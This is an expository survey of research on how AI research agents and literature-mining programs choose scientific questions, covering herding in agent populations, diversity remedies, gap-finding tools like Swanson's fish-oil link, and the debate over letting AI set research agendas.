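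The safety proposals come closer to testing that ability, but the two tests use different standards. *TasteVal* scores proposals by their results and *TASTE* by their agreement with researchers, so a low score on *TASTE* could mean poor judgment or justified disagreement. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure how well models choose projects, asked them to predict which papers would gather citations fastest. The models did badly, but the benchmark's developers suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure. Using it would also reward models for picking already crowded topics.

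## How groups of AI agents divide their attention

Some developers now run thousands of research agents at once, so the range of questions a group studies matters more than what one agent prefers. Agents tend to have narrow preferences. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 ideas from research agents and found them more concentrated than human papers in the same areas. But a group's search can be broader or narrower than its members' individual preferences, depending on what the agents know about one another.

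Suppose a model picks one popular topic 60 percent of the time and each of ten others 4 percent of the time. If 100 copies choose independently, about 60 will pick the popular topic, but the chance that no copy picks a particular one of the other ten is only about 2 percent. If later copies can see the earlier choices and favor the topics picked most often, some of those ten may not be picked at all. If somebody assigns the topics, the model's own preference hardly matters.

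### Choosing papers with and without a crowd

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's choices. The experiment used 1,000 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in ten communities of 100. Each agent received the titles and abstracts of the 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and could pick as many as it would read in full. The agents in each community chose one after another, and in five of the communities they saw how many earlier members had picked each paper.

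| | No counts shown | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Papers picked per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers picked at least once in an average community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers picked at least once in any of the five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Gini coefficient (higher means more concentrated) | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Papers that account for 80% of a community's picks | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The 500 agents that saw counts covered about as many papers between them as 100 agents that didn't. They picked fewer papers each, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the Gini coefficients hardly changed when Chupilkin randomly discarded picks until every community had the same number.

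The counts mostly strengthened preferences the agents already had, since the papers' popularity rankings with and without counts correlated at 0.95. But chance differences in early choices also influenced later ones. When a paper was 10 percentage points more popular than expected among a community's first ten agents, it stayed 3.1 points more popular than expected among the other 90 if they saw counts, and 0.2 points if they didn't.

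A second experiment showed that popularity itself caused some of the later choices. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal and gave a random ten of them five invented picks each. In a paired community, the other ten papers got the invented picks instead. Over ten pairs of communities, agents picked a paper 60 percent of the time when it had this head start and 14 percent of the time when it didn't. Part of this gap probably comes from agents neglecting the papers that still showed zero picks, so the gap overstates how much a head start adds to a paper's normal appeal.

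This comes close to pure herding. In the theory of informational cascades, copying can be sensible because everyone has run a private test. Copies of one AI model that receive the same abstracts have no private evidence, so they can learn little from the counts except what the model tends to pick. However, the agents never had to spend time reading what they picked, and the study didn't test whether a broader reading list leads to better research.

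### How often early choices redirect a group

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 13 models, using songs instead of papers. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. A song's share of this group's recommendations was the measure of its own appeal.

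Another 16 groups of 720 agents per model saw running totals of earlier recommendations. Eight of these groups saw the titles in random order, and eight saw the most recommended songs at the top. To measure how far a group strayed from the songs' own appeal, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all songs of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is a song's share of recommendations in the group that saw totals, and *q* is its share in the group that didn't. Suppose there are only two songs, equally popular when nobody sees totals. The divergence is 0.19 if showing totals leads to an 80–20 split, and 0.37 if it leads to a 90–10 split.

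Early choices usually had a lasting effect. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did when songs were listed in random order. This was true of all 13 models when popular songs were listed at the top.

More capable models diverged less. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 when popular songs were listed first and −0.55 when the order was random, though the second figure was just short of statistical significance. With popular songs first, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people had in a similar experiment from 2006, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

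The people in that earlier experiment also recovered from early mistakes. In 15 of their 16 groups, choices matched the songs' own appeal better in the second half than in the first. The models showed no consistent recovery, and even those less easily swayed didn't always recover. But the people had listened to recordings and downloaded songs, so some of the difference may come from the task.

Greater capability alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5, still followed invented picks in Chupilkin's experiment. Giving agents more evidence of their own may help. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, the groups' choices stayed closer to the songs' own appeal.

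### Conversations that stay in one place

Agents can also narrow their ideas without any popularity counts. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal, and repeated this three times for each of five models. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped moving further from where it began. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely.

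The researchers tried 13 remedies, including mixing models from different companies, telling agents to be diverse and interrupting them with random material. None reliably broadened the conversation. Making word choice more random gave one model, Phi-4, a vocabulary 36 times as large, yet its conversations became narrower. Training a model to be more varied made separate conversations differ, but only because each broke down into different repetitive nonsense.

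A single agent responding to its own earlier output leveled off in much the same way, so copying between agents can't be the whole cause. Kong and colleagues suspect that models reinforce whatever already dominates the text in their context. This may matter less in research, where experiments keep adding new information, than it did for three agents with nothing to discuss and no access to the outside world.

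### Rules that keep a search broad

The simplest rule is to let agents work separately. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, tested this on 100 problems in which agents had to find a formula that fit the data. Each team had five agents and 50 calls to a small language model. The score rose by one point each time the error shrank tenfold.

| How the five agents communicated | Median number of different formula types | Average score compared with no communication (95% interval) |
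|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.5 | – |
| Each read everyone's answers from the previous round | 7 | +0.10 (−0.08 to +0.34) |
| Through one central agent | 5 | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.13) |
| In a ring, each reading the agent before it | 2 | −0.33 (−0.49 to −0.18) |

The ring did worst although it had few connections. Its five agents took turns and read the latest answer, so one idea could pass through all of them in a single round. The result seems to contradict Zollman's finding that sparse communication can protect a group from settling too early, but how fast ideas spread may matter more than the number of connections. Shi and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism.

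Splitting the 50 calls among ten separate agents instead of giving them all to one raised the average score by 0.70, although the median gain was only 0.11. Even then, the formulas beat simply guessing the average on only 38 of the 100 problems. Producing more types of formula didn't consistently improve scores. However, *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) cites work in which teams that communicated beat independent agents when they had clear feedback and enough computing power.

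A compromise is to have agents write down their own ideas before any discussion, or to divide them into subgroups. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested both on research proposals in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Writing first produced the most varied ideas at the start, while subgroups became more varied midway and kept criticizing one another for longer. But subgroups seemed to make the proposals of one reasoning model, o1-mini, less varied. Increasing the group size from three to seven agents raised the effective number of different ideas in the proposals only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

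Developers can also assign each agent a region to search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. Methods were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. The agents closed 97 percent when each was given a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Detailed workflows hurt their progress, so a hint about where to begin may work better than a full plan.

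Trying a wider range of methods doesn't always help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), groups of five agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small models. The agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly, and groups that explored more widely did no better. Each group could test about 150 methods against a clear score, so refining a good early idea may have been enough.

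### Shared records of what agents have tried

A shared record should save agents from repeating one another's work, but it can also show them all which approach is winning. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents a shared record for nearly 12 days. The agents had to set up a new language model using parts and predictions of existing models, without training it. They posted 1,703 results, ideas and checks, including failures. The first 18 scored attempts produced about 98 percent of the total improvement, and most later work built on a single line of ideas.

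After five days, Zhang and colleagues added a display of neglected approaches and told eight of the agents to read it first. Within three hours of restarting, one of those agents set a new record by working on a part of the model that the others had mostly ignored. The result is encouraging, but the score improved by only about 0.005 over the rest of the run, compared with 1.5 over the whole run. Because the researchers made both changes at once and had no comparison group, they can't tell whether the display or the instructions helped, or whether the agents would have branched out anyway.

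Recording failures also has a drawback. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* cites a finding that agents given a history of failed attempts solved far fewer tasks than agents that started fresh.

Other rules are still proposals. Chupilkin suggests showing agents underexplored papers instead of popular ones, or giving them complementary parts of the literature to search. In the closest test so far, the *IdeaTaste* experiment, assigning topics made agents' proposals much more varied.

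In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) propose having agents act as mavericks, followers and skeptics who compete for computing time. Laboratories would share results at occasional conferences, so they could test different approaches before learning which was ahead. If reviewers could see applicants' reputations, a lottery would choose among proposals near the funding line.

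Asaria and colleagues have run a version of their society with about ten thousand agents. An AI judge of boldness scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the judges of method and value did, so either the agents proposed few bold projects or that judge was too harsh. The team could find out by rescoring the same proposals after changing the judge's instructions. They haven't yet compared their society with an unorganized group or a central planner using the same computing budget.

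### Running the same group again

Such comparisons are rarely possible in human science. As Asaria and colleagues point out, no funder can rerun a decade with a different proportion of risk-takers. The years after AlexNet happened only once, so nobody can see how many computer scientists would have joined the rush into AI if they had known less about one another's choices. With agents, a developer can hide the counts, restart the group from the same point and repeat the run until chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

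People can also take part in parallel experiments, as they did in the 2006 song study, but thousands of scientists can't repeat their careers. Repeated runs of one model are weak evidence about other models, since subgroups didn't suit o1-mini. A developer would therefore need to repeat the comparison when changing models, and measure what the group discovers as well as how widely it searches.

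## Systems built to find questions researchers overlook

Developers who give each AI agent a different starting point still have to decide where the neglected questions are. The scientific literature can help. A system trained on it may pick up scientists' habits, but a program can also use the same papers to find combinations nobody has published on and search those gaps deliberately. Information scientists have tried this since the 1980s. They find gaps easily but have much more trouble telling a neglected question from a bad one.

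### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose blood flow in the cold. He wasn't a physician and ran no experiments. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes how Swanson found a few reports that Raynaud's patients had thicker blood and stiffer red blood cells than normal. He then searched articles about blood that didn't mention Raynaud's, and learned that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

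One approach is to look for cases where one group of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and no paper links A to C. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, recounts that Swanson used this approach to connect magnesium with migraine.

A trial soon supported the first idea. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the fish-oil group could typically stand the cold for 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, the kind not caused by another disease. In 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, the doctors could no longer set off an attack, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. This difference is weak evidence because there were so few patients, and an exact test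 gives a p-value of about 0.16.

In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) welcomed the trial as support for his method. But DiGiacomo and colleagues explained their interest in fish oil by its effects on blood vessels, so they may have reached the idea without him. If so, Swanson had found a promising question that others were about to ask anyway. Few researchers seem to have followed it up. *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a 2025 review of Raynaud's treatments, still cites the same trial for fish oil and calls for more rigorous studies.

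Later attempts to automate the method show how much Swanson's own judgment contributed. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program ranked everything connected to Raynaud's, including links already known, by the number of intermediate topics. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, while magnesium ranked 166th for migraine. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* reports that only 8 percent of the 1,852 linking terms found in a search of papers from before 1986 were useful. Filtering out poor terms raised fish oil only from 141st to 80th.

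As Bekhuis points out, developers commonly tested new programs by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's links, because nobody had agreed on a better test. A program can pass by ranking a few famous successes highly, even if nearly everything else on its list is wrong.

### Predicting what scientists will find next

Swanson looked for topics that no paper had connected. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, also considered who was in a position to connect them. They built a network in which each paper links its authors to the materials and properties it mentions.

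A simulated walker starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarization that can be reversed). It picks a random paper on that property, then a random author or material from the paper, then another paper with the same author or material, and so on. The walker can reach a material that has never appeared in a paper with ferroelectricity if someone who studies ferroelectricity has worked with that material or has a co-author who did. The program then removes the authors from the recorded walks and learns which materials and properties tend to appear near one another. Its predictions are the 50 materials closest to the property.

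Sourati and Evans used only papers published before a chosen date, then checked how many of the 50 predictions scientists later reported. They compared this with the success rate of an earlier model trained on the words of abstracts:

| What the program had to find | Prediction date | Success rate relative to the text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds with one of three energy-related properties, from 100,000 candidates | 2001 | About 2 times |
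| Treatments for 100 diseases, from about 4,000 approved drugs | 2001 | 1.4 times |
| Treatments and vaccines for COVID-19 | 2020 | 3.5 to 3.8 times |

For COVID-19, a prediction counted as correct if the treatment entered a clinical trial, whether or not it worked. Within a year, 38 percent of the program's predicted treatments had entered trials, compared with 10 percent of the text-only model's. One was the hormone progesterone, which the walker reached through papers on virology, immunology and differences between the sexes. Doctors testing progesterone gave similar reasons for trying it. The program is therefore good at predicting which treatments scientists will test, which is a different skill from predicting which will work.

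Including authors in the network explains only part of the gain. A version that almost never stepped through an author still did much better than the text-only model, perhaps because it ignored vague words in abstracts. Including authors helped most when few papers covered a property.

The results also depend on how many walks the program takes. Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, found that extra walks can make the predictions worse, and that the best number usually becomes clear only once the discoveries are known. They choose the number in advance by checking whether the program's top candidates resemble materials already known to have the property. On average, this method came within 1.86 percentage points of the best possible choice.

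### Steering away from the crowd

If scientists soon find the combinations close to them, they should be slow to reach distant ones. Sourati and Evans used this reasoning to search for ideas people would miss. They scored each material's promise with the text-only model, and its distance from the property by the number of steps through shared authors separating the two. A setting called β controlled how the program weighted these scores. At β = 0, it used only promise. Positive values favored materials far from the scientists who study the property, and negative values favored nearby ones. At 1 or −1, it used only distance.

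As β rose above zero, scientists became much less likely to publish the program's suggestions, and they usually took longer to reach the ones they did publish. By the end of the study, they had taken up none of the COVID-19 suggestions made with β above 0.4.

Most of these suggestions were untested, so Sourati and Evans scored them using theory. For thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, they used the power factor, a measure of electrical performance that physicists can calculate from quantum mechanics. For ferroelectric materials, they used polarization estimated from the symmetry of the crystal. For drugs, they measured how close the drug was to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* gives these drug scores for 176 of 400 diseases.

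Average scores stayed high until β reached about 0.4, while the share of suggestions that scientists later published fell at much lower values of β. In the cases Sourati and Evans show, the scores rose above the average for published discoveries before falling. They identify 0.2 to 0.3 as the best range and describe hypotheses in it as "very likely to yield successful scientific results."

This claim goes well beyond the evidence. The power factor leaves out how well a material conducts heat, which also determines whether it is a useful thermoelectric. Closeness in a protein network can't show whether a drug would help a patient or make the disease worse. The comparison also favors the untested suggestions, because chemists had to make the published materials and get them to work. A suggested compound could have an excellent score and still be toxic or impossible to make.

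### When a gap means failure

An unpublished combination may be one that nobody thought of, or one that failed in several laboratories that never wrote it up. Suppose a fraction *q* of possible links are real, scientists have already tested a fraction *t* of them, and they publish every success but no failures. The share of unpublished links that are real is then

*q*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *qt*)

If one possible link in ten is real, this gives:

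| Share of links that scientists have quietly tested | Share of the unpublished links that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

This is a good argument for looking far from where most researchers work. If hundreds of people know both subjects and none has published on the connection, some of them have probably tried it. If hardly anyone knows both, the lack of papers is weak evidence about whether the idea works. But connections between distant subjects may also be less likely to be real, which could cancel the advantage. Sourati and Evans suggest adding claims that scientists know to be false, which would help, but many of these are never published.

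Distance between authors is also of little use in fields where people publish on many subjects. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, found that nearly any two ideas in machine learning were within two steps of each other. They instead trained one model to judge whether a combination of ideas is coherent, meaning that the ideas could plausibly belong in one paper, and another to judge whether any group of authors is likely to think of it. After converting both judgments to a common scale, they ranked combinations of three ideas by

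(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

To test the ranking, they trained the models on papers from before 2025 and checked how many of the 10,000 top-ranked combinations, out of 1.14 million, appeared in papers from 2025. When they ranked by coherence alone, 762 appeared, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of those had not appeared in any earlier paper, 2.4 times as many as expected by chance. Setting β to 0.4 raised the number of new combinations to 40, but at 0.9 none of the top 10,000 appeared in 2025 papers. The test counts only ideas that people reached within a year, so it is least informative about ideas that researchers are unlikely to pursue.

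Artiles and colleagues then had ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees score ideas without knowing their source. The team's method tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 4.03, but combinations drawn at random scored 3.75, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 3.68. Claude wrote up all the ideas, so it may have made even random combinations sound sensible. The random ideas did much worse when an automated system ran small computer experiments on each idea and another AI model compared the reports. As in Si and colleagues' experiment, carrying out the ideas may have exposed weaknesses that readers missed, although the switch from human raters to an AI judge could also explain the difference.

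The method doesn't show why people haven't pursued a combination. Artiles and colleagues warn that scientists may have avoided some ideas for ethical or safety reasons, and that a search for unlikely ideas could uncover them.

### Prompting for variety

A model that is simply asked for new ideas tends to repeat the same ones, as the unguided agents in *IdeaTaste* did. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, attribute this to two problems. First, every session with a model draws on the same pooled knowledge, whereas people start from different places because they know different things. Second, early ideas in a session influence later ones, which psychologists call fixation and which also happens in people.

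Deng and colleagues tested remedies on a task that asked for ideas for fitness products. They had 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions produce ten ideas each, and a language model sorted the ideas by type of exercise or health goal, psychological need and form of product. The people's ideas covered 208 different combinations, and GPT-4o's covered 89. Telling each session to answer as a different famous fitness entrepreneur raised GPT-4o's total to 164. Using randomly chosen ordinary characters instead, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208. The ordinary characters gave the sessions more varied starting points, but each session then explored a narrower range of ideas.

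To reduce fixation, the researchers had the model list ten short titles and revise them to be more different before writing them out. With 83 people or sessions in each group, the model using ordinary characters and this procedure produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people working normally. The procedure didn't help people.

Nobody judged whether the fitness products were good, and the participants were online volunteers rather than specialists, so asking a model to imitate a birdwatcher may not give a physicist better questions. The need to remedy the lack of variety may be growing, though, because the first ideas from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol were even less varied than GPT-4o's.

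### Training for originality

Training can also change how a model searches. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, built a system named after "night science", the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to the orderly testing of "day science". Before writing a proposal, the system can search papers, simulate a debate, or reverse an assumption. It also sets how adventurous each step is, so a search can stay close to the topic or go to a distant field.

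Kargupta and colleagues trained the system on the titles of 4,414 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation, rewarding it more when GPT-4.1 rated its proposals as unlike earlier work, feasible and relevant. They then compared its proposals for 491 other titles with plans that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the funded projects' summaries and papers. A model trained to predict citations estimated likely impact, and GPT-5.1 rated originality when given the earlier paper closest to each proposal.

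| System | Beat the funded project on predicted impact | Beat the funded project on originality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, without the training | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Night Science, 14B version | 33.2% | 68.7% |
| Night Science, smaller 8B version | 29.9% | 56.3% |
| 8B version, also rewarded for its intermediate steps | 26.2% | 61.6% |

Training clearly raised the proposals' originality ratings, but the reward had used a similar standard, so some of the gain may come from fitting the proposals to this kind of judge. Two people checked a subset and agreed with the models' judgments 72 to 77 percent of the time. The lower impact scores could mean that the ideas were worse, but a model that predicts citations may also give unpopular topics lower scores, and the reconstructed plans benefited from knowledge of how the projects turned out.

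The last row shows how rewarding novelty can go wrong. The extra reward favored steps that opened new directions and contributed to the final proposal. It made individual proposals more original but lowered their predicted impact and narrowed the range of approaches across proposals. When asked how to improve online video lectures, the version with this reward proposed planting deliberate mistakes for students to find. The idea is distinctive, but the proposal also contained unverifiable numerical claims.

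### Tests outside the computer

No laboratory has confirmed an overlooked idea from any of the systems from 2023 onwards. Sourati and Evans relied on calculations, Artiles and colleagues ran computer experiments, and the other two teams assessed written ideas. In 2015, Evans told Inside Science that DARPA, a US defense research agency, was funding his team to have robots test potential cancer treatments that scientists were unlikely to try, but his 2023 paper with Sourati contains no such experiments.

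Robots have chosen their own experiments for years, but the two that King (2026) describes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* did not look for questions that people had neglected. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself, choosing experiments that would separate rival hypotheses. Eve screened possible drugs and chose experiments that would make the search efficient.

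The small fish-oil trial and the work on the gene *Sfpq* come closest to a confirmation. Richardson and colleagues picked *Sfpq* partly because nobody had studied it in aging. In both cases, people used their own knowledge to pick one idea from many.

Thermoelectric materials would allow a fairer test, because laboratories can measure their performance directly. Chemists could try to make 50 compounds that Sourati and Evans's program suggests with β between 0.2 and 0.3, and another 50 that it predicts scientists will find soon. They would also need a third group, chosen at random from compounds with equally good calculated scores. If the first group did no better than the third, avoiding compounds that scientists were likely to study would have added nothing to choosing by calculated score. The chemists would have to publish the failures too, or the next program would count those compounds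 as untried.

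## Whether scientists should keep choosing the questions

Even with a program that lists neglected questions, someone has to decide which ones to pursue. For now scientists usually decide, though many consult a language model first. Some researchers want AI systems to choose more of the questions, because scientists tend to choose cautiously and follow one another. Whether that would help depends on how good the AI systems' choices are and how much they differ from scientists' own.

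### Who supplies the question now

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists often asked it to propose something to investigate when they were exploring possible directions. When they were developing a particular research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

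Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology site, reports in its account of the study, *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), that about 68 percent of the scientists sent at least three messages about research ideas. In 35 percent of messages about ideas, the scientist supplied a specific question, in 36 percent they asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had, and in 23 percent they asked it to propose a question.

The last figure may understate ChatGPT's influence. If a scientist asks for ten possible questions, picks one and then sends 20 messages about refining it, only one message in 21 asks for a proposal, even though ChatGPT suggested the question. Xu (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports that Liao considers it an important open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers.

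All three authors work for OpenAI, which benefits if scientists appear to find ChatGPT useful and to remain in charge. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), which announced the free-access program these scientists had joined, the company promised to speed up their research "while keeping them in control." Scientists who sign up for such a program are probably keener on AI than most. Software sorted the messages into types, and nobody read them to check the sorting because the study was protecting privacy.

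The researchers also surveyed 251 of the scientists, and nearly all expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Of the 367 reasons they gave, 52 percent were about finishing tasks faster, 23 percent about finding more promising questions, and 14 percent about exploring a wider range of questions. But Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, warned that using AI to come up with ideas could concentrate research on the same popular topics, according to Xu.

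*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study largely by Google and Google DeepMind researchers, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a similar shift toward safer questions and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They also reported more insights from across fields, so the overall effect on the range of research is unclear.

### The argument for letting AI choose

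The argument against leaving the agenda to scientists has three premises:

1. Scientists choose cautiously and crowd onto the same topics.
2. These habits cost science valuable discoveries.
3. AI systems would choose better.

The conclusion of the argument is that AI systems should take over choosing at least some research questions. It also depends on the assumption that changing who chooses would work better than changing the conditions in which scientists choose.

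In *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (2016), the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano wrote that the limits of human thinking leave scientific discovery at the level of a "cottage industry". In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), he proposed building AI systems that could make Nobel-worthy discoveries by 2050. These systems would have to choose their own research topics as well as carry out the research.

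Kitano objects mainly to scientists pursuing whatever they expect to be significant. This approach fails when an important discovery depends on earlier findings that look trivial, which he calls the horizon problem. Suppose a steady line of research yields findings worth 5 units every year. A slow one yields 1 unit a year for three years, then has a 30 percent chance of a discovery worth 100. Over four years, the steady line is worth 20 units and the slow one 33 on average. But a scientist who looks only a year ahead will always choose the steady line.

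Kitano proposes that AI systems generate and test as many hypotheses as possible without first ranking them by importance. He compares this to genomics, where biologists went from measuring a few genes picked by intuition to measuring all of them. But biologists still wrote mostly about the familiar genes. Kitano's answer is to automate the slow follow-up experiments too, so that scientists don't have to reserve them for the hypotheses they favor.

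He also expected critics to say that asking the right question matters more than brute force. He replied that early AI researchers said much the same about chess, and massive computing proved them wrong. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and became stronger still. By analogy, a system that ignored scientists' habits might find things they never would.

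Kitano acknowledged that science differs from Go in that the possible hypotheses may be infinite, the data contain errors, and experiments cost far more than simulated games. He thought these problems were manageable, at least if the first systems concentrated on how molecules interact. But even there, at a dollar a test, trying every pair of chemicals in Foster and colleagues' network once would cost $16.4 billion, and trying every group of three would cost about $990 trillion.

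An AI system would therefore still have to choose what to test. Kitano accepts this and calls learning how to sample the possible hypotheses one of the most important areas of research. The result of each game showed whether AlphaGo Zero had played well, but science has no comparable score for whether a question was worth asking, and more computing can't provide one.

Guangming Daily's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026) describes a system that produces ideas faster than scientists can test them. The system, from Google DeepMind, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed 380,000 as stable, but experiments have confirmed fewer than 0.2 percent. Li Guojie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argues that such large numbers of plausible hypotheses waste resources on low priorities. The low percentage means that someone has to decide which crystals to make. It doesn't mean the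 predictions were wrong, since nobody may have tried to make most of the crystals.

Kitano doesn't expect AI to make every major discovery, and in OIST's *When robots become researchers* he said "the robots aren't going to take over." He expects scientists to influence the systems, because developers will get money and users only if scientists find their products useful. This is realistic, but it could undermine his plan, because if scientists prefer systems whose suggestions seem sensible to them, developers will have a reason to build in the habits he wants to escape.

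### Where the argument can fail

Each of the main objections disputes a different part of the argument:

| Objection | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| Failed risky projects often go unpublished, so scientists may be bolder than their papers suggest | Scientists choose cautiously |
| Incremental work is often valuable, and many untried ideas are bad | Their caution costs discoveries |
| AI systems learned from the same literature and may repeat its biases | AI would choose better |
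| Careers and grants reward caution | Changing who chooses is the best remedy |

Scientists' caution also varies by field. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), another version of Bao and colleagues' study, reports that social scientists tolerate more risk than life scientists do. A change that made sense in cell biology might therefore be less useful in sociology.

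Any way of choosing research questions will miss some good ones, so finding good questions that scientists missed isn't enough to show that their caution harms science. That would also require an affordable alternative that would miss fewer good questions, or less important ones. The claim that caution is harmful therefore depends partly on the claim that AI would choose better, which is currently the hardest part of the argument to support.

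AI systems can produce workable questions. Guangming Daily describes a set of research agents built by Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University. In 14 runs, the agents produced 79 candidate questions, and 87 percent met three basic conditions: the data included the necessary variables, the research design suited the data, and the statistical method was feasible. But a question can meet these conditions and still be dull, and another researcher, who had looked at nearly all of the more than 200 AI-written papers from a University of Zurich team, thought very few of the topics were worth pursuing. This is one person's opinion, and the same researcher might think little of most topics that economists choose.

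Zhang (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, describes a more promising case. Dewpoint Therapeutics, a drug company, was looking for ways to dissolve condensates, which are droplet-like clusters of molecules inside cells. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist system suggested sticking them together instead, which might stop cells from reading a gene called MYC. Dewpoint's researchers had never considered this and found the idea attractive. But it could still fail in the laboratory, and the researchers had already chosen the general problem. Likewise, the models in *TasteVal* beat experts at choosing experiments only after someone had set the goal.

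### Reasons to keep people choosing

Some researchers think letting AI choose the questions would be a mistake even if it became good at it. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn of scientific monocultures, in which one approach crowds out the others and leaves science more vulnerable to error. Similarly, a farmer who plants a single crop may work more efficiently but can lose everything to one disease.

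Messeri and Crockett describe how this could happen. In a "monoculture of knowing", scientists favor the questions that AI tools handle well. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers similarly used questionnaires more, which are easy to put online, and measured actual behavior less. Scientists may then believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools.

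In a monoculture of knowers, one point of view replaces many. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that scientists' topics correlate with their race and gender, so a more varied group of scientists probably covers more topics. An AI system reflects its training data and the people who built it, but its users may think it is neutral.

Supporters of AI can reply that science had monocultures long before AI. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that earlier scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook their shared outlook for objectivity. A new tool can also make more questions answerable, as AlphaFold seems to have done for some obscure proteins. But if AI lets scientists publish more, competitive pressure can still spread its methods, even when every user is competent and knows what the tools leave out. Messeri and Crockett identify a real risk, but they don't measure its size.

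In *After science*, James Evans and Eamon Duede conclude that science will have to rely increasingly on human curiosity. They think people's ability to control nature is beginning to outpace their understanding of it. For example, a chemist might use AI to find a better catalyst without learning why it works. They worry that this could weaken the curiosity that leads people to new questions.

But an unexplained success can also make people more curious. Developers might give AI systems something like curiosity, although Evans and Duede say few have tried. In the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, Evans's group suggests using good prediction programs to identify surprising results. If a program predicts that a compound will melt at 200 degrees and it melts at 350, the difference is worth explaining. This would probably help scientists notice anomalies, but many surprises come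 from faulty measurements, and someone would still have to decide which ones to investigate.

Another argument for human choice is that bad incentives should be fixed by changing them, not by having AI choose the questions. Evans's group says that local incentives push scientists to optimize what they already know, and that AI doesn't have to narrow research. A scientist whose grant depends on steady results will probably choose the safest of ten AI proposals, just as she would choose the safest of her own.

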